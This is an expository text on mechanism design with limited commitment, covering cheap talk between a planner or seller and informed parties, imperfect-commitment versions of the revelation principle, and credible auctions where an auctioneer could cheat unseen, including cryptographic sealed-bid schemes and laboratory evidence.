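A social choice rule specifies only the best outcome in each state. A planner's preferences also determine what she does when she is unsure of the state, which can affect whether she reaches her goal. Suppose the clinic planner in the original example values a midway clinic at 4 instead of 7. Her goal is unchanged, but she now sends the mobile clinic in the babbling equilibrium, where she learns nothing. The mobile clinic is worth 6 to her, and picking a village at random is worth 5. If the outbreak is in East, West's mayor can credibly say so, because the mayor prefers a building in East to the mobile clinic only in that case. The babbling equilibrium therefore fails the test, and the planner reaches her goal without commitment.

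The same change is harmful in the version without a mobile clinic. If West is slightly more likely to have the outbreak, a planner who knows nothing now builds there. West's mayor doesn't want to object, and East's mayor would object wherever the outbreak was, so the babbling equilibrium survives, although it failed when the planner valued midway at 7.

A planner who can't commit to a full outcome function may still bind herself to what Baliga and colleagues call a "constitution", a restriction on the outcomes she may choose. The original clinic planner, who values midway at 7, would gain from one that forbade building there. She would then choose the mobile clinic when uninformed, which would give the mayors a reason to tell her the truth. She would get 10 in every equilibrium that passes the test, whereas without the constitution she would get 7 in the babbling equilibrium.

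Baliga and colleagues trace their approach to Gary Becker's work on the family. In Becker's "rotten kid" theorem, a benevolent father shares resources so that every member gains when the family as a whole does. Selfish children then act in the family's interest, and the father never has to make a threat he would not want to carry out. The father's preferences are enough because his generosity gives the children a stake in his goal, whereas the mayors have no such stake in the planner's goal.

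Choosing a planner with suitable preferences doesn't always work. Baliga and colleagues construct an exchange economy with four states and a monotonic goal that a committed planner could achieve. They prove that an uncommitted planner could not be sure of achieving it, whatever her preferences among the other outcomes.

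## A seller who can commit to prices and to nothing else

A shop honours the price on the tag, but it makes no promise about how it sets that price or how it uses what a customer tells the assistant. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) study this kind of seller in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*. She talks with a single buyer, then posts a menu of prices that she must honour. She is also the designer, and her goal is her own profit.

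### Three levels of commitment in one market

In the main example, the seller offers two goods. Her costs are equally likely to be type A or type B, and the buyer is equally likely to be any of three types. Neither knows the other's type.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost to seller A** | $168 | $246 |
| **Cost to seller B** | $270 | $30 |
| **Value to buyer 1** | $492 | $330 |
| **Value to buyer 2** | $546 | $210 |
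| **Value to buyer 3** | $84 | $306 |

Suppose first that she posts the best menu for her actual costs. Seller A offers good 1 for $546, good 2 for $306 and the pair for $798. Buyer 1 values the pair at $822, but he could gain $24 by buying good 2 alone, so she can charge him at most $798 for the pair. Seller B wants to sell the pair to both buyer 1 and buyer 2, so she charges $756, the most that buyer 2 will pay, and sells good 2 alone to buyer 3 for $306. From buyers 1, 2 and 3 respectively, seller A earns $384, $378 and $60, and seller B earns $456, $456 and $276. The seller's average profit is $335.

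Now suppose both sides report their types to a fully binding mechanism. The seller's best mechanism changes only the price buyer 1 pays for the pair, to $822 with seller A and $774 with seller B. Her average profit rises to $342. Buyer 1 reports before he knows which seller he faces. If he reports honestly, he gains $0 with seller A and $48 with seller B, an average of $24. Posing as buyer 3 also gains him $24. If he posed as buyer 2, he would gain $66 with seller B, but with seller A he would have to take good 1 for $54 more than it is worth to him.

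The seller can't run this mechanism by posting prices, because each menu would reveal her costs. Buyer 1 would then take good 2 alone from seller A and the $756 pair from seller B. The seller could hide the prices until buyer 1 has reported, but then she would charge $822 whatever her costs were, because nobody can check her costs. If buyer 1 foresaw this, he would pose as buyer 3.

Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser describe a contract that earns the same $342 but whose terms make no reference to costs. The buyer can choose the pair for $798, good 2 for $306, or a third option in which the seller decides whether to sell him good 1 for $546 or the pair for $756. Seller A prefers to sell good 1 and seller B the pair, so each makes the intended choice. But the buyer must now be bound by his choice. If buyer 1 could walk away after choosing the third option, he would accept the pair from seller B and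 refuse good 1 from seller A, for an average gain of $33.

Cheap talk doesn't require such a contract. The seller asks which good the buyer values more and then posts a menu. Buyers 1 and 2 both answer "good 1". After that answer the seller no longer offers good 2 alone, so seller A can charge buyer 1 the full $822. Seller B still charges $756, because she can't tell buyer 1 from buyer 2. If buyer 1 answers honestly, he gains $0 from seller A or $66 from seller B, an average of $33, while answering "good 2" would gain him $24. He is honest only because he doesn't know the seller's costs, and he would lie if he knew he was facing seller A.

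| Arrangement | Price of the pair to buyer 1 (seller A, seller B) | Seller's profit | Buyer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted menu | $798, $756 | $335 | $15 |
| Talk, then a posted menu | $822, $756 | $339 | $11 |
| Fully binding mechanism | $822, $774 | $342 | $8 |

Talk therefore gives the seller $4 of the $7 that full commitment would add. The buyer would rather not have the conversation, but staying silent doesn't help him, because the seller can announce that she will treat silence as "good 1".

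### Why one good is not enough

With a single good, every buyer wants what he says to lower the price. Suppose a buyer values a good at $100, $50 or $10, with probabilities of 5%, 30% and 65%, and the seller's cost is $40 or $0, with probabilities of 40% and 60%. Without talk, she charges $50 whatever her cost. Her expected profit is $11.90 and the buyer's expected surplus is $2.50.

The buyer could propose a code in which he says "B" if his value is $50 and "A" otherwise. The seller would charge $50 after "B". After "A", she would charge $100 if her cost is $40 and $10 if it is zero. These prices are her best replies to an honest buyer, and both sides would gain, with $15.60 for her and $2.70 for him. But the code fails because a buyer with a value of $50 gains nothing by saying "B" and expects $24 from saying "A", so he would say "A" instead.

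Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that every such scheme fails when there is one good. For any number of messages and rounds, each equilibrium with talk gives every type of buyer and seller the same payoff as some equilibrium in which the messages carry no information. Messages may still affect the price. If the seller's cost is 1 and the buyer's value is 0 or 2, she might charge 2 after "my value is 2" and refuse to sell after "my value is 0". But a buyer with value 0 would not have paid 2 anyway. The proof shows that messages can differ only in that some lead a high-cost seller not to offer the good when she would not have sold it anyway.

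A buyer whose preferences have a second dimension has something to concede. In one example, a car dealer has a single car, red or blue, which cost her $30, and the buyer learns its colour only when the dealer quotes a price. Half of all buyers are enthusiasts, who value a car at $48 in their favourite colour and $46 in the other. The rest are sticklers, who value it at $40 in their favourite colour and at nothing in the other. Half of each group prefers red and half prefers blue. Without talk, the dealer charges $46 and sells only to enthusiasts, for an expected profit of $8 and an expected buyer surplus of $0.50.

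If buyers first name their favourite colour, a dealer with a matching car charges $40 and sells to everyone who named that colour. A dealer with the wrong colour still charges $46. The dealer's expected profit rises to $9 and the buyer's surplus to $2.

This equilibrium is more delicate than the one with two goods. An enthusiast buys the car in either colour, and pays $40 if it is the colour they named and $46 if it is the other. If red and blue are equally likely, the average price is $43 whichever colour they name, so they gain nothing by either honesty or lying. If buyers thought red even slightly more likely, every enthusiast would say "red".

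Repeated dealings can make talk useful even with one good. In another example from Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, a good costs nothing to produce and the buyer's value is $4 or $9, drawn again each round. Every fourth round, the buyer reveals his value and pays exactly that. For the next three rounds, the seller charges $4 if he reported $9, and $9 if he reported $4. Claiming $4 when his value is $9 gains him $5 now but costs him three rounds at the $4 price, which are worth $6.10 to him if each round counts for 90% of the one before. The seller keeps her side only because the buyer would otherwise stop revealing his value. Her incentive is small, since over four rounds honesty is worth $15.58 to her and cheating $15.48.

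### When the designer learns too much

Under the revelation principle, a designer can always ask for the truth if she is bound to a rule for using it. A designer who is only partly bound will later use the information as she likes, so she may prefer not to have it. In an example by Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz, she does worse when she learns the whole truth than when she learns nothing.

A firm hires a worker who is slow or fast with equal probability. The contract sets a wage for each report, but the firm chooses the speed of work y afterwards. Working at speed y is worth 10y − y² to the firm if the worker is slow and 10y − y²/4 if the worker is fast. The worker's disutility is y²/5 if slow and y²/6 if fast. The wage is already settled when the firm picks the speed, so the firm ignores this disutility. It sets a speed of 5 for a worker it knows to be slow and 20 for one it knows to be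 fast.

If both types report honestly, the firm has to pay a fast worker 67.5 to compensate for that speed, and a slow worker 5. Its expected profit is 26.25. If it asks for no report, it sets a speed of 8 for everyone, pays 12.8 and earns 27.2.

The firm can do better by learning a little about the worker's type. *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Bester and Strausz, 2001) shows that, with one agent, the designer can still use a mechanism in which the agent reports a type and honesty is optimal, but the agent may not always be honest. Here the firm pays 5 for "slow" and 20 for "fast". A fast worker always says "fast", and a slow worker says "fast" half of the time and "slow" the other half. After hearing "fast", the firm is only two-thirds sure that the worker is fast, so it sets a speed of 10. A slow worker is willing to randomise because either report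 gives him zero. The firm earns 27.5.

The firm does better still with a device that garbles the worker's report. *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (Bester and Strausz, 2003) has the worker report privately to a device, which then sends a message to the firm. The best device always passes on "fast" and changes "slow" to "fast" about one time in five, which raises the firm's profit to 28.7. Profit is higher because honesty only has to be worthwhile on average, while a worker who randomises must be indifferent between the two messages. A slow worker loses 4 when the device sends "fast" and gains 1 when it sends "slow", so the worker must not be free to quit after hearing the message.

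If the firm could commit to a speed for each report, it would choose speeds of about 4 and 12 and earn 40.1. Controlling information therefore recovers less than a fifth of what the firm loses because it cannot commit to speeds.

Laura Doval and Vasiliki Skreta extended the idea of a device to dealings over many periods in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*. Their replacement for the revelation principle separates what the agent puts into a mechanism from what the designer gets out of it. The agent reports a type θ, which the designer never sees. The mechanism then draws an output μ with probability β(μ | θ), and this output is itself a belief about the agent's type. The outcome for that period depends on μ alone. With finitely many types and outputs, the belief must be the correct one given the rule that produced it:

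μ(θ) = μ₀(θ) β(μ | θ) / Σ μ₀(θ′) β(μ | θ′),

where μ₀ is the designer's belief beforehand and the sum runs over all types θ′. The agent must also be willing to take part and to report honestly, and the designer must want to carry out whatever she does next, given μ. Doval and Skreta prove that such mechanisms reproduce every equilibrium outcome of every other mechanism a designer could offer one period at a time.

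For example, a shop has two months to sell a lamp that costs it nothing. The customer values the lamp at $100 with probability 0.8 and at $50 otherwise, and both sides value a dollar next month at 90 cents now. If the shop could commit to charging $100 in both months, it would earn $80 on average.

Suppose instead that the shop sets next month's price next month, and that the customer's report this month reveals their true value for the lamp. If the customer reports a value of $50, the shop will charge $50 next month. A customer with a value of $100 could claim $50, wait, and gain $50 next month, which is worth $45 now. To prevent this, the shop can charge at most $55 this month. It then expects to receive 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = $53.

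A machine could take the customer's report in private. If the customer reports $100, the machine sells the lamp for $100 with probability ¾. Otherwise there is no sale. A shop that sees no sale thinks the two values equally likely, because each value combined with no sale has a probability of 0.2. It expects $50 from either price, so it is willing to charge $100 next month. The customer gains nothing by lying, and the shop earns 0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = $78, nearly as much as with full commitment. The machine needs only two outputs, one that leaves the shop certain the value is $100 and one that leaves it thinking the two values equally likely.

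In this example, a customer who told the truth only three times in four would do as well as the machine, but this isn't guaranteed with a continuous range of values. Skreta showed in 2006 that posted prices are best for the seller if she sees what the buyer tells the mechanism. With the richer mechanisms, Doval and Skreta find that rationing the good can earn her strictly more. To use the machine, the shop must also commit to not looking at the report.

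Buyers may be reluctant to reveal a high value because they fear worse terms later, which is known as the ratchet effect. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) finds that this effect can eliminate the gains from adjusting prices to a buyer's history, no matter how weakly the buyer's values are linked over time. It also finds that some gains can remain when the values are negatively correlated or the goods are substitutes. *Purchase history and product personalization* (2021) describes the same problem for online shops. A richer product line suits customers better, but each purchase then reveals more about them, which the shop can use to set later prices.

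These repairs apply to a single informed agent. Bester and Strausz, in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, indicate that their repair does not extend to several agents. Evans and Reiche (2008), in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, show that with payments it does, unless two or more agents have private information. With several bidders, a trusted mediator can help. In *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* (2026), a seller can't commit to how hard she will work with the winner after the auction, so a mediator runs it and controls what she learns from it.

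### When the designer has secrets

The seller of two goods also had a secret, and a fully binding mechanism earned more partly by hiding it. A seller who uses the same mechanism repeatedly may not be able to keep such a secret. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2025) considers a seller who knows whether demand is high or low, each with probability ½. A buyer values the good at either 1 or ½, and the probability of 1 is ⅔ when demand is high and ⅓ when it is low. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 1.5 when it is high, and the buyer must agree before learning which price applies. A buyer with a value of 1 thinks high demand has probability ⅔ and so expects to pay 1, while a buyer with a value of ½ expects to pay ½. The seller therefore takes the whole surplus, 0.75 on average.

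If demand stays the same and the buyer returns, the first price reveals everything. A buyer who paid 1.5 never comes back. Doval and Smolin prove that when the secret doesn't affect the buyer's own value for the good, a seller in this position can do no better than if everyone knew it. Here she would charge ½ when demand is low and 1 when it is high, and earn 0.58. She is completely bound to her mechanism, but she can't stop the buyer from learning how it works.

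The strength of a commitment can also be secret. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li 2026), a borrower offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower then either repays or hands over whatever she owns. The loan is worth twice its size to her. If the investor is sure of repayment, the borrower does best to offer 50%. The investor lends 0.5, and she repays 0.75 and keeps 0.25. But she will repay 0.75 only if she would lose at least that much by defaulting. A borrower who owns 0.24 can credibly offer only 20%, and keeps 0.16.

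If the investor can't tell which borrower he faces, both offer 20% and keep 0.16, however unlikely the poorer one is. This holds in every equilibrium that passes a standard test of what the investor may infer from an unexpected offer. If both offered a higher rate at which only the richer one would repay, the investor would lend less for fear of default. The richer borrower could then offer a slightly lower rate, which helps only someone who means to pay it, and the investor would recognise her by it. Being bound therefore helps the borrower only if the investor can see that she is bound. Li uses this to explain why credit ratings come in broad bands, where each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest member of the band.

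### An auction the seller may call off

Companies often ask for non-binding expressions of interest before deciding whether to hold a sale. *Pre-auction strategic communication* (Yan, 2026) models a seller who follows the rules of any auction she starts, but hears from the bidders before deciding whether to hold one and on what terms. In one example, two bidders each have a value drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2. The seller has an outside offer of 1, which she loses if she holds the auction.

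With full commitment, the seller would hold the auction only if at least one bidder's value was above 1.5, and would set a reserve price of 1.5, a plan worth 1.296 to her. This plan fails if she can choose any auction after the talk. On hearing one "high" and one "low", she would favour the bidder who said "low", to make the other pay more. A bidder just above the threshold would then rather say "low". Bidders will be honest only if a single "low" cancels the auction, and she will cancel only if an auction with one low bidder would earn less than 1. That requires a threshold no higher than about 0.85.

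The seller can solve the problem just by promising to set the same reserve price for both bidders. A bidder with a value of 1.6 who says "low" then gets no preferential treatment and risks there being no auction. If both bidders say "low", the best auction would earn the seller only 0.84, so she takes the outside offer even though she hasn't promised to.

| What binds the seller | When she holds an auction | Expected payoff |
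|---|---|---|
| Auction rules, no talk | Always | 1.037 |
| Auction rules, after talk | Both values above 0.85 | 1.139 |
| Auction rules and a common reserve, after talk | At least one value above 1.5 | 1.296 |
| Everything | At least one value above 1.5 | 1.296 |

The third row depends on bidders who don't mind lying. Yan shows that if they dislike lying even a little, those below the threshold will state their exact values. A seller who hears "1.3" will then hold an auction instead of taking 1. The only threshold that survives is 1, which is worth 1.148 to her, and none survives if she can also set separate reserves.

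### If the goal is total gain

A threshold of 1 is worse for Yan's seller than a threshold of 1.5, but it produces a larger total surplus for the seller and bidders together. At 1, she sells to a bidder exactly when at least one bidder values the item above her outside offer. At 1.5, she turns bidders away in a third of those cases.

In the two-good market, a designer who wanted the largest total gain would be indifferent among the three arrangements. In each of them the buyer gets a good exactly when he values it above its cost, so the total is always $350, the most the market can yield. Commitment only moves money from the buyer to the seller. In the car showroom, talk raises the total from $8.50 to $11, also the maximum. But in a larger example from Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, with six goods and nine types of buyer, the best single round of talk for the seller raises her profit from $40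 to $42.50 and lowers the total from $50 to $49.17. A second round raises her profit to $45.

With one good, the two goals call for different rules. In Myerson's market, an object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $100 or $20 to the buyer. A seller who posts her own price asks $100 in either case. The average total gain is $30, she keeps all of it, and by the one-good theorem talk can't change that. Under Myerson's binding rule, one trade in six fails when only one side is eager, and the average total gain is $33.33. If every worthwhile trade took place, it would be $35.

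Some loss of this kind is usually unavoidable. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) cites the theorem of Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that, under weak assumptions, no mechanism that runs without outside money achieves all the gains from trade. The best feasible mechanism always secures at least half of those gains, according to a recent proof cited in *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026). The theorem assumes that each side can refuse to take part once it knows its own value. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser note that if both sides sign before they know their values, a suitable payment scheme achieves all the gains from trade.

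A seller who already knows her value would not choose Myerson's rule, because it would cut her expected profit from $30 to $16.67. Somebody else would have to impose it.

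## An auctioneer who can break the rules unseen

Yan's seller could call off an auction, but once she held one she followed its rules. An auctioneer may also break the rules when nobody would notice. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If Ada bids 100 and Ben bids 60, Ada should pay 60. But if only the auctioneer sees the bids, she can invent a bid of 95 and charge Ada 95, because Ada can't check whether that bid was real.

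A second-price auction is a direct revelation mechanism in which each bidder reports the most they would pay, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Honesty is a dominant strategy under this rule because a bidder's report affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do. If the auctioneer invents a bid just below the highest one, the winner pays almost their full bid, so bidders have a reason to report less than they would pay.

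How much less depends on how much cheating she expects. Suppose there are two bidders, whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the auctioneer always sets the price a fraction s of the way from the lower bid to the higher one. (A price of 95 is seven-eighths of the way from 60 to 100.) If Ben bids a fraction k of his value, and Ada has value v but bids the same fraction of some other number z, her expected payoff is proportional to

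vz − k(1 + s)z²/2.

This is largest at z = v when k = 1/(1 + s), so in equilibrium both bidders bid that fraction of their values. With an honest auctioneer, s = 0 and both bid their full values. With s = 7/8, both bid about 53% of their values. If Ada's value is 100 and Ben's is 60, they then bid 53 and 32, and Ada pays 51, compared with 60 if the auctioneer is honest.

The auctioneer's average revenue is 33.3 whatever s is, so cheating gains her nothing once the bidders expect it. But she can't simply stop, because a higher price always earns her more once the bids are in. The rule she announced still satisfies the incentive constraints, but the bidders respond to the rule they expect her to use.

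### Innocent explanations

To study this problem, Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, assume that the auctioneer speaks to each bidder privately, as if by telephone. A bidder observes only this conversation, whether they won and what they paid. A deviation from the rules is safe if everything each bidder observes has an innocent explanation, meaning that an honest auctioneer could have produced the same observation if the other bidders had had different values. Let oᵢ(S, θ) be what bidder i observes when the auctioneer follows the rules, S, and the types are θ. A strategy S′ is safe if, for every bidder i and all types θ, there are types θ̂₋ᵢ for the others such that

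oᵢ(S′, θ) = oᵢ(S, (θᵢ, θ̂₋ᵢ)).

A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation gives the auctioneer a higher expected payoff than following the rules. In the second-price auction, charging Ada 95 is safe because Ben might have bid 95, but charging her 105 is unsafe because she bid only 100.

Akbarpour and Li cite several real cases. An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out fake "chandelier" bids to suggest higher demand. A trade newsletter reported that some online advertising exchanges raised their minimum prices after the bids came in.

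The usual safeguards against such cheating have limits. Reputation works slowly because safe deviations are, by definition, those a bidder can't detect at once, although frequent bidders may find suspicious patterns in the statistics. A neutral outsider could run the auction, but auction houses normally earn a commission that rises with the price, partly because a linear share of revenue motivates them to work hard. Bidders could compare bids, but if even one keeps their bid secret, the auctioneer can attribute the invented bid to that person.

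### Any two of three properties

Akbarpour and Li consider auctions of a single item that maximise the auctioneer's expected revenue. Bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution, which meets a standard regularity condition, and only the winner pays. An auction is static if the auctioneer contacts each bidder once, and strategy-proof if honesty is a dominant strategy. They prove that such an auction can be static, strategy-proof or credible, or any two of these, but not all three. Each pair of properties leaves one familiar format, with a suitable reserve price:

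| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

(The result for the ascending auction assumes that prices rise in steps, along with some technical conditions.)

A static auction can't have both of the other properties. Suppose Ada sends one message and, if she wins, owes either 60 or 95 depending on the other bidders' messages. Whenever she owes 60, the auctioneer can charge her 95 and claim that the others' messages led to that price. So in a credible static auction, the winner's price can depend only on the winner's own message. But honest bidding is a dominant strategy only if the price depends on the other bidders' messages instead. The first-price auction is credible because the winner pays their own bid, so the auctioneer can't overcharge them unseen, but it leads everyone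 to bid less than their value.

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, so the auctioneer never learns how high the winner would have gone. Suppose Ben drops out at 60. The auctioneer could pretend that someone else is still bidding and ask Ada for 80. But the auctioneer knows only that Ada's value is above 60, so Ada would agree with probability ½ and the expected revenue would be 40, which is less than the 60 the auctioneer gets for certain by stopping there.

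The general proof is by contradiction. Whatever safe deviation the auctioneer tries, each bidder's best strategy is still to stay in until the price reaches their value. If a deviation were profitable, she could therefore announce it openly as the rule of a new auction, and the bidders would behave the same way. The new auction would then earn more than the original, which is impossible because the original already earns the most that any auction can.

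The ascending auction is therefore credible only because it already serves the auctioneer's goal. With these values, the best reserve price is 50. If the auctioneer promised no reserve and Ben dropped out at 20, she would do better to raise the price to 50. Ada would accept with probability ⅝, for an expected revenue of 31.25 instead of 20.

This limits the revelation principle. The second-price auction is the direct version of the ascending auction, and both give the item to the same bidder at the same price. The two are interchangeable if the auctioneer has to follow the rules, but if the auctioneer can cheat unseen, only the ascending auction works as announced, because bidders in the second-price auction "reveal too much", as Akbarpour and Li put it.

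### A laboratory test with sellers who can cheat

The theory assumes that an auctioneer takes every safe opportunity to raise the price. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (Dianat and Freer, 2023) tested this assumption with students in groups of two buyers and one seller. Buyers' values were whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the seller received the price. Each student played ten rounds of one kind of auction and was regrouped at random each round so that sellers could not build a reputation.

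A computer enforced the rules in a first-price auction and in one version of the second-price auction. In another version, the seller saw both bids and could choose either buyer and any price up to that buyer's bid. Everyone learned from the instructions both the second-price rule and the seller's freedom to ignore it. Selfish sellers should then charge the full bid, and buyers who foresee this should bid half their value, as in a first-price auction.

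| Auction | Predicted bid, share of value | Actual bid, share of value | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 50% | 74% | 50 |
| Second-price, seller free to cheat | 50% | 83% | 53 |
| Second-price, rule enforced | 100% | 101% | 36 |

Of the 48 sellers who could cheat, 3 never overcharged, 22 sometimes did and 23 always did, but only six always charged the full bid. On average, sellers took 60% of the gap between the two bids. By the formula k = 1/(1 + s), buyers who cared only about their expected earnings should then have bid about 63% of their value. They bid more, but buyers in the first-price auction also bid well above the prediction, so both auctions raised much more than the predicted 33. The difference between their revenues of 53 and 50 was not statistically significant in the last five rounds.

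Dianat and Freer suspected that sellers disliked breaking a stated rule, so they reran the auction with 72 new participants and left the second-price rule out of the instructions, without changing what sellers could do. Sellers took 27 percentage points more of the gap, and buyers bid less, at 75% of value, about the same as in the first-price auction. Stating the rule therefore restrained sellers somewhat even though nobody enforced it, and buyers seem to have expected this.

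Each additional 10 tokens between the bids also made sellers about four percentage points more likely to overcharge. A dislike of breaking rules may therefore offer less protection when the stakes are high. The experiment did not include an ascending auction, where, in theory, a seller has no reason to cheat.

### Sealing the bids in code

Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, found a way to keep honest bidding without the many rounds of an ascending auction. Each bidder first combines their bid with a random number to produce a code, and sends the code. Nobody can work out the bid from the code alone. Later the bidder reveals both numbers, and anyone can check that they produce the same code. Cryptographers call such a code a commitment, because the bidder can't change the bid after sending it.

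Suppose a third bidder, Cy, joins Ada and Ben, and their values are 100, 60 and 30. The reserve price is 50. In the version by Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2023), in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, everyone sees every message as soon as anyone sends it, and the auction has five steps:

1. Ada, Ben and Cy each broadcast a sealed bid and pay a deposit.
2. The auctioneer announces that bidding has closed.
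3. All three broadcast their bids and random numbers, and everyone checks them against the codes.
4. Ada has the highest revealed bid. She wins and pays the second-highest revealed bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher, which here is 60.
5. Everyone who revealed their bid gets their deposit back. Anyone who didn't reveal loses it to the winner.

The auctioneer can't invent a bid of 95 after seeing Ada's 100, because nobody sealed a bid of 95 in the first step. But the auctioneer can seal one herself in that step under a false name. If Ada then reveals 100, the auctioneer reveals the 95 and Ada pays 95. If Ada reveals 80 instead, revealing the 95 would prevent the sale, so the auctioneer hides it and sells the item to Ada for 60.

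The deposits deter this. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the auctioneer always seals a fake bid of 95 but hides it when it would block a sale. Without deposits, her expected revenue rises from 53.1 to 56.8. With deposits of 50, it falls to 20.2, because she usually has to give up 50 to make a sale. The deposit goes to the winner because the auctioneer would lose nothing by forfeiting it to herself.

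Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a deposit equal to the reserve price is enough if high values become rare at least as quickly as in an exponential distribution, even if there is no broadcast and the auctioneer passes on all the messages. If high values are more common, the proof fails because the auctioneer gains more from very high fake bids and can also manipulate the order of events. She could tell Ben and Cy that bidding has closed and have them reveal their bids, while telling Ada that it is still open. She would then know what she could get from Ben if Ada dropped out, and could use that to choose a fake bid to show Ada, while the auction looked normal to each bidder.

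Broadcasting prevents this, because the auctioneer can add messages but can't delay, change or hide anyone else's. She must seal her fake bids before anyone reveals a real one. Chitra and colleagues show that, with broadcasting, a large enough deposit works for many distributions with more high values, but it may have to be very large. If there are three bidders and doubling a price divides the share of bidders willing to pay it by four, the deposit in their proof is 24 times the reserve price. If doubling the price only halves that share, Ferreira and Weinberg show that no deposit is enough, even with a single real bidder.

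The scheme also makes several other assumptions:

- Nobody can break the codes or alter them unseen. With a badly designed code, the auctioneer could turn Ada's sealed bid into a sealed bid that is lower by 1 without knowing what either bid is.
- The other bidders reveal their bids. Honesty is an equilibrium but no longer a dominant strategy, since a rival could decide whether to reveal after seeing the codes.
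- Somebody reliably returns or confiscates the deposits. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) gives this job to a smart contract, a program that runs on a public ledger, and extends the auction to some sales with several winners.

Unlike many protocols for secure joint computation, the scheme does not need most participants to be honest, so it still works if the auctioneer creates thousands of fake bidders. But everyone learns the losing bids. Akbarpour and Li note that many bidders want privacy because a rival could exploit the information, and that auctioneers often forbid bidders from sharing it, to prevent collusion.

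### Costs and capacities that bidders can't check

In the trilemma, everyone knows the right reserve price. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) assumes instead that only the seller knows what the item costs her, and that this cost affects the reserve she should set. It finds that the optimal first-price auction is then no longer credible.

In their example, each of two bidders values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is 0 or 0.7. The best reserve is 1 at the lower cost and 2 at the higher one. A seller with a cost of 0 tells the first bidder that the reserve is 1 and receives a bid of 5/3. If she tells the second bidder the same, she will get 5/3 whatever happens. If she claims that the reserve is 2, she has an even chance of a bid of 2 and can otherwise still accept the first bid, so she expects

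½ · 2 + ½ · 5/3 = 1.83.

The second bidder sees nothing wrong, because a seller with a cost of 0.7 would have set a reserve of 2. Once bidders expect such tricks, the first bids less and the seller is worse off. In this example, she could avoid the problem without losing profit by always setting a reserve of 2. But if her cost can take any value in a range, the best reserve varies with it, and Banchio and colleagues prove that no static auction is then both optimal and credible.

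The ascending auction still works. If the first bidder is willing to pay 1.5, the seller can ask the second to beat 1.5 and then go back to the first, so she doesn't need to guess how much more the second might pay. A descending auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts, lacks this advantage and may not be credible.

The first-price auction becomes credible again if the seller publicly announces the reserve price. It also becomes credible if she publicly sets one deadline for all bids and tells everyone the reserve before collecting any information from them. However, she might make a secret deal with one bidder before the public announcement. Banchio and colleagues show that the ascending auction can also withstand such deals, while the first-price auction may not.

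*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the trilemma to an operator who sells shared computing and network capacity. In its simulated markets, inflating what real customers paid gained the operator at most about 0.02% of the total value of the services, while inventing customers gained 0.9% to 2.2%. Broadcasting or sealed codes can prevent both. Giving the operator no share of the revenue also works, but under the paper's conditions this guarantee fails if the operator has any ownership stake.

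Neither solution stops a supplier from understating its capacity. A supplier who receives a share of the payments can gain by doing so, because scarcity raises prices. The codes show that the operator applied the rule correctly to the stated capacity, but not that this figure is true. Lovén and colleagues propose a payment rule that removes the incentive to understate if the supplier's cost is known.

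### A price above the bid

All these results assume that the auctioneer avoids any deviation a bidder would detect. This assumption holds only if bidders would respond to such a deviation, for example by refusing to pay, suing or warning others. *Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies what happens when bidders can't commit to refusing a price above their bid. Its motivating case is online platforms, which may collect information from people long before setting a price.

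In a first-price auction with two bidders and values between 0 and 100, a bidder with a value of 80 bids 40. The platform can work out the value from the bid and ask for 80. The bidder can see the overcharge but is still willing to pay it, so detection doesn't stop the platform from breaking its rule. Bidders who expected this would no longer bid half their value. With a single bidder, Sornwanee proves that the only possible outcome is the ordinary monopoly price, here 50, whatever the bidder says. This agrees with Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's finding that talk changes nobody's payoff when there is one good.

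### Credible rules and good rules

A rule can be credible whether or not it is a good one. A first-price auction with Ada, Ben and Cy is credible with or without a reserve price, because the winner knows what they should pay. Without a reserve, the bidder who values the item most always gets it, the average total gain is 75, and the auctioneer's average revenue is 50. With a reserve of 50, the item goes unsold one time in eight, which lowers the average total gain to 70.3, but average revenue rises to 53.1. The bidders can detect a breach of either rule, so the rule the auctioneer announces determines whether the auction favors total gain or revenue.

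Credible rules can also treat bidders unequally. If the auctioneer expects some bidders to have higher values than others, the ascending auction that earns her the most may require one bidder to offer $100 to beat another's $50. Akbarpour and Li show that she will follow this rule even though she could equalise the prices without being detected.

In the ascending auction and the sealed-code auction, the auctioneer's goal limits what she can credibly promise. Suppose she wants revenue but promises a sealed-code auction with no reserve. She can seal a fake bid of 50 and always reveal it, so she never loses a deposit. The fake bid works exactly like a reserve of 50, raising her average revenue from 50 to 53.1 and sometimes leaving the item unsold. Everyone sees the bid of 50, but nobody can tell that it is fake. The fake bidder would be much easier to expose if bidders' identities were published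 with their bids, which Banchio and colleagues describe as common practice in US spectrum auctions.

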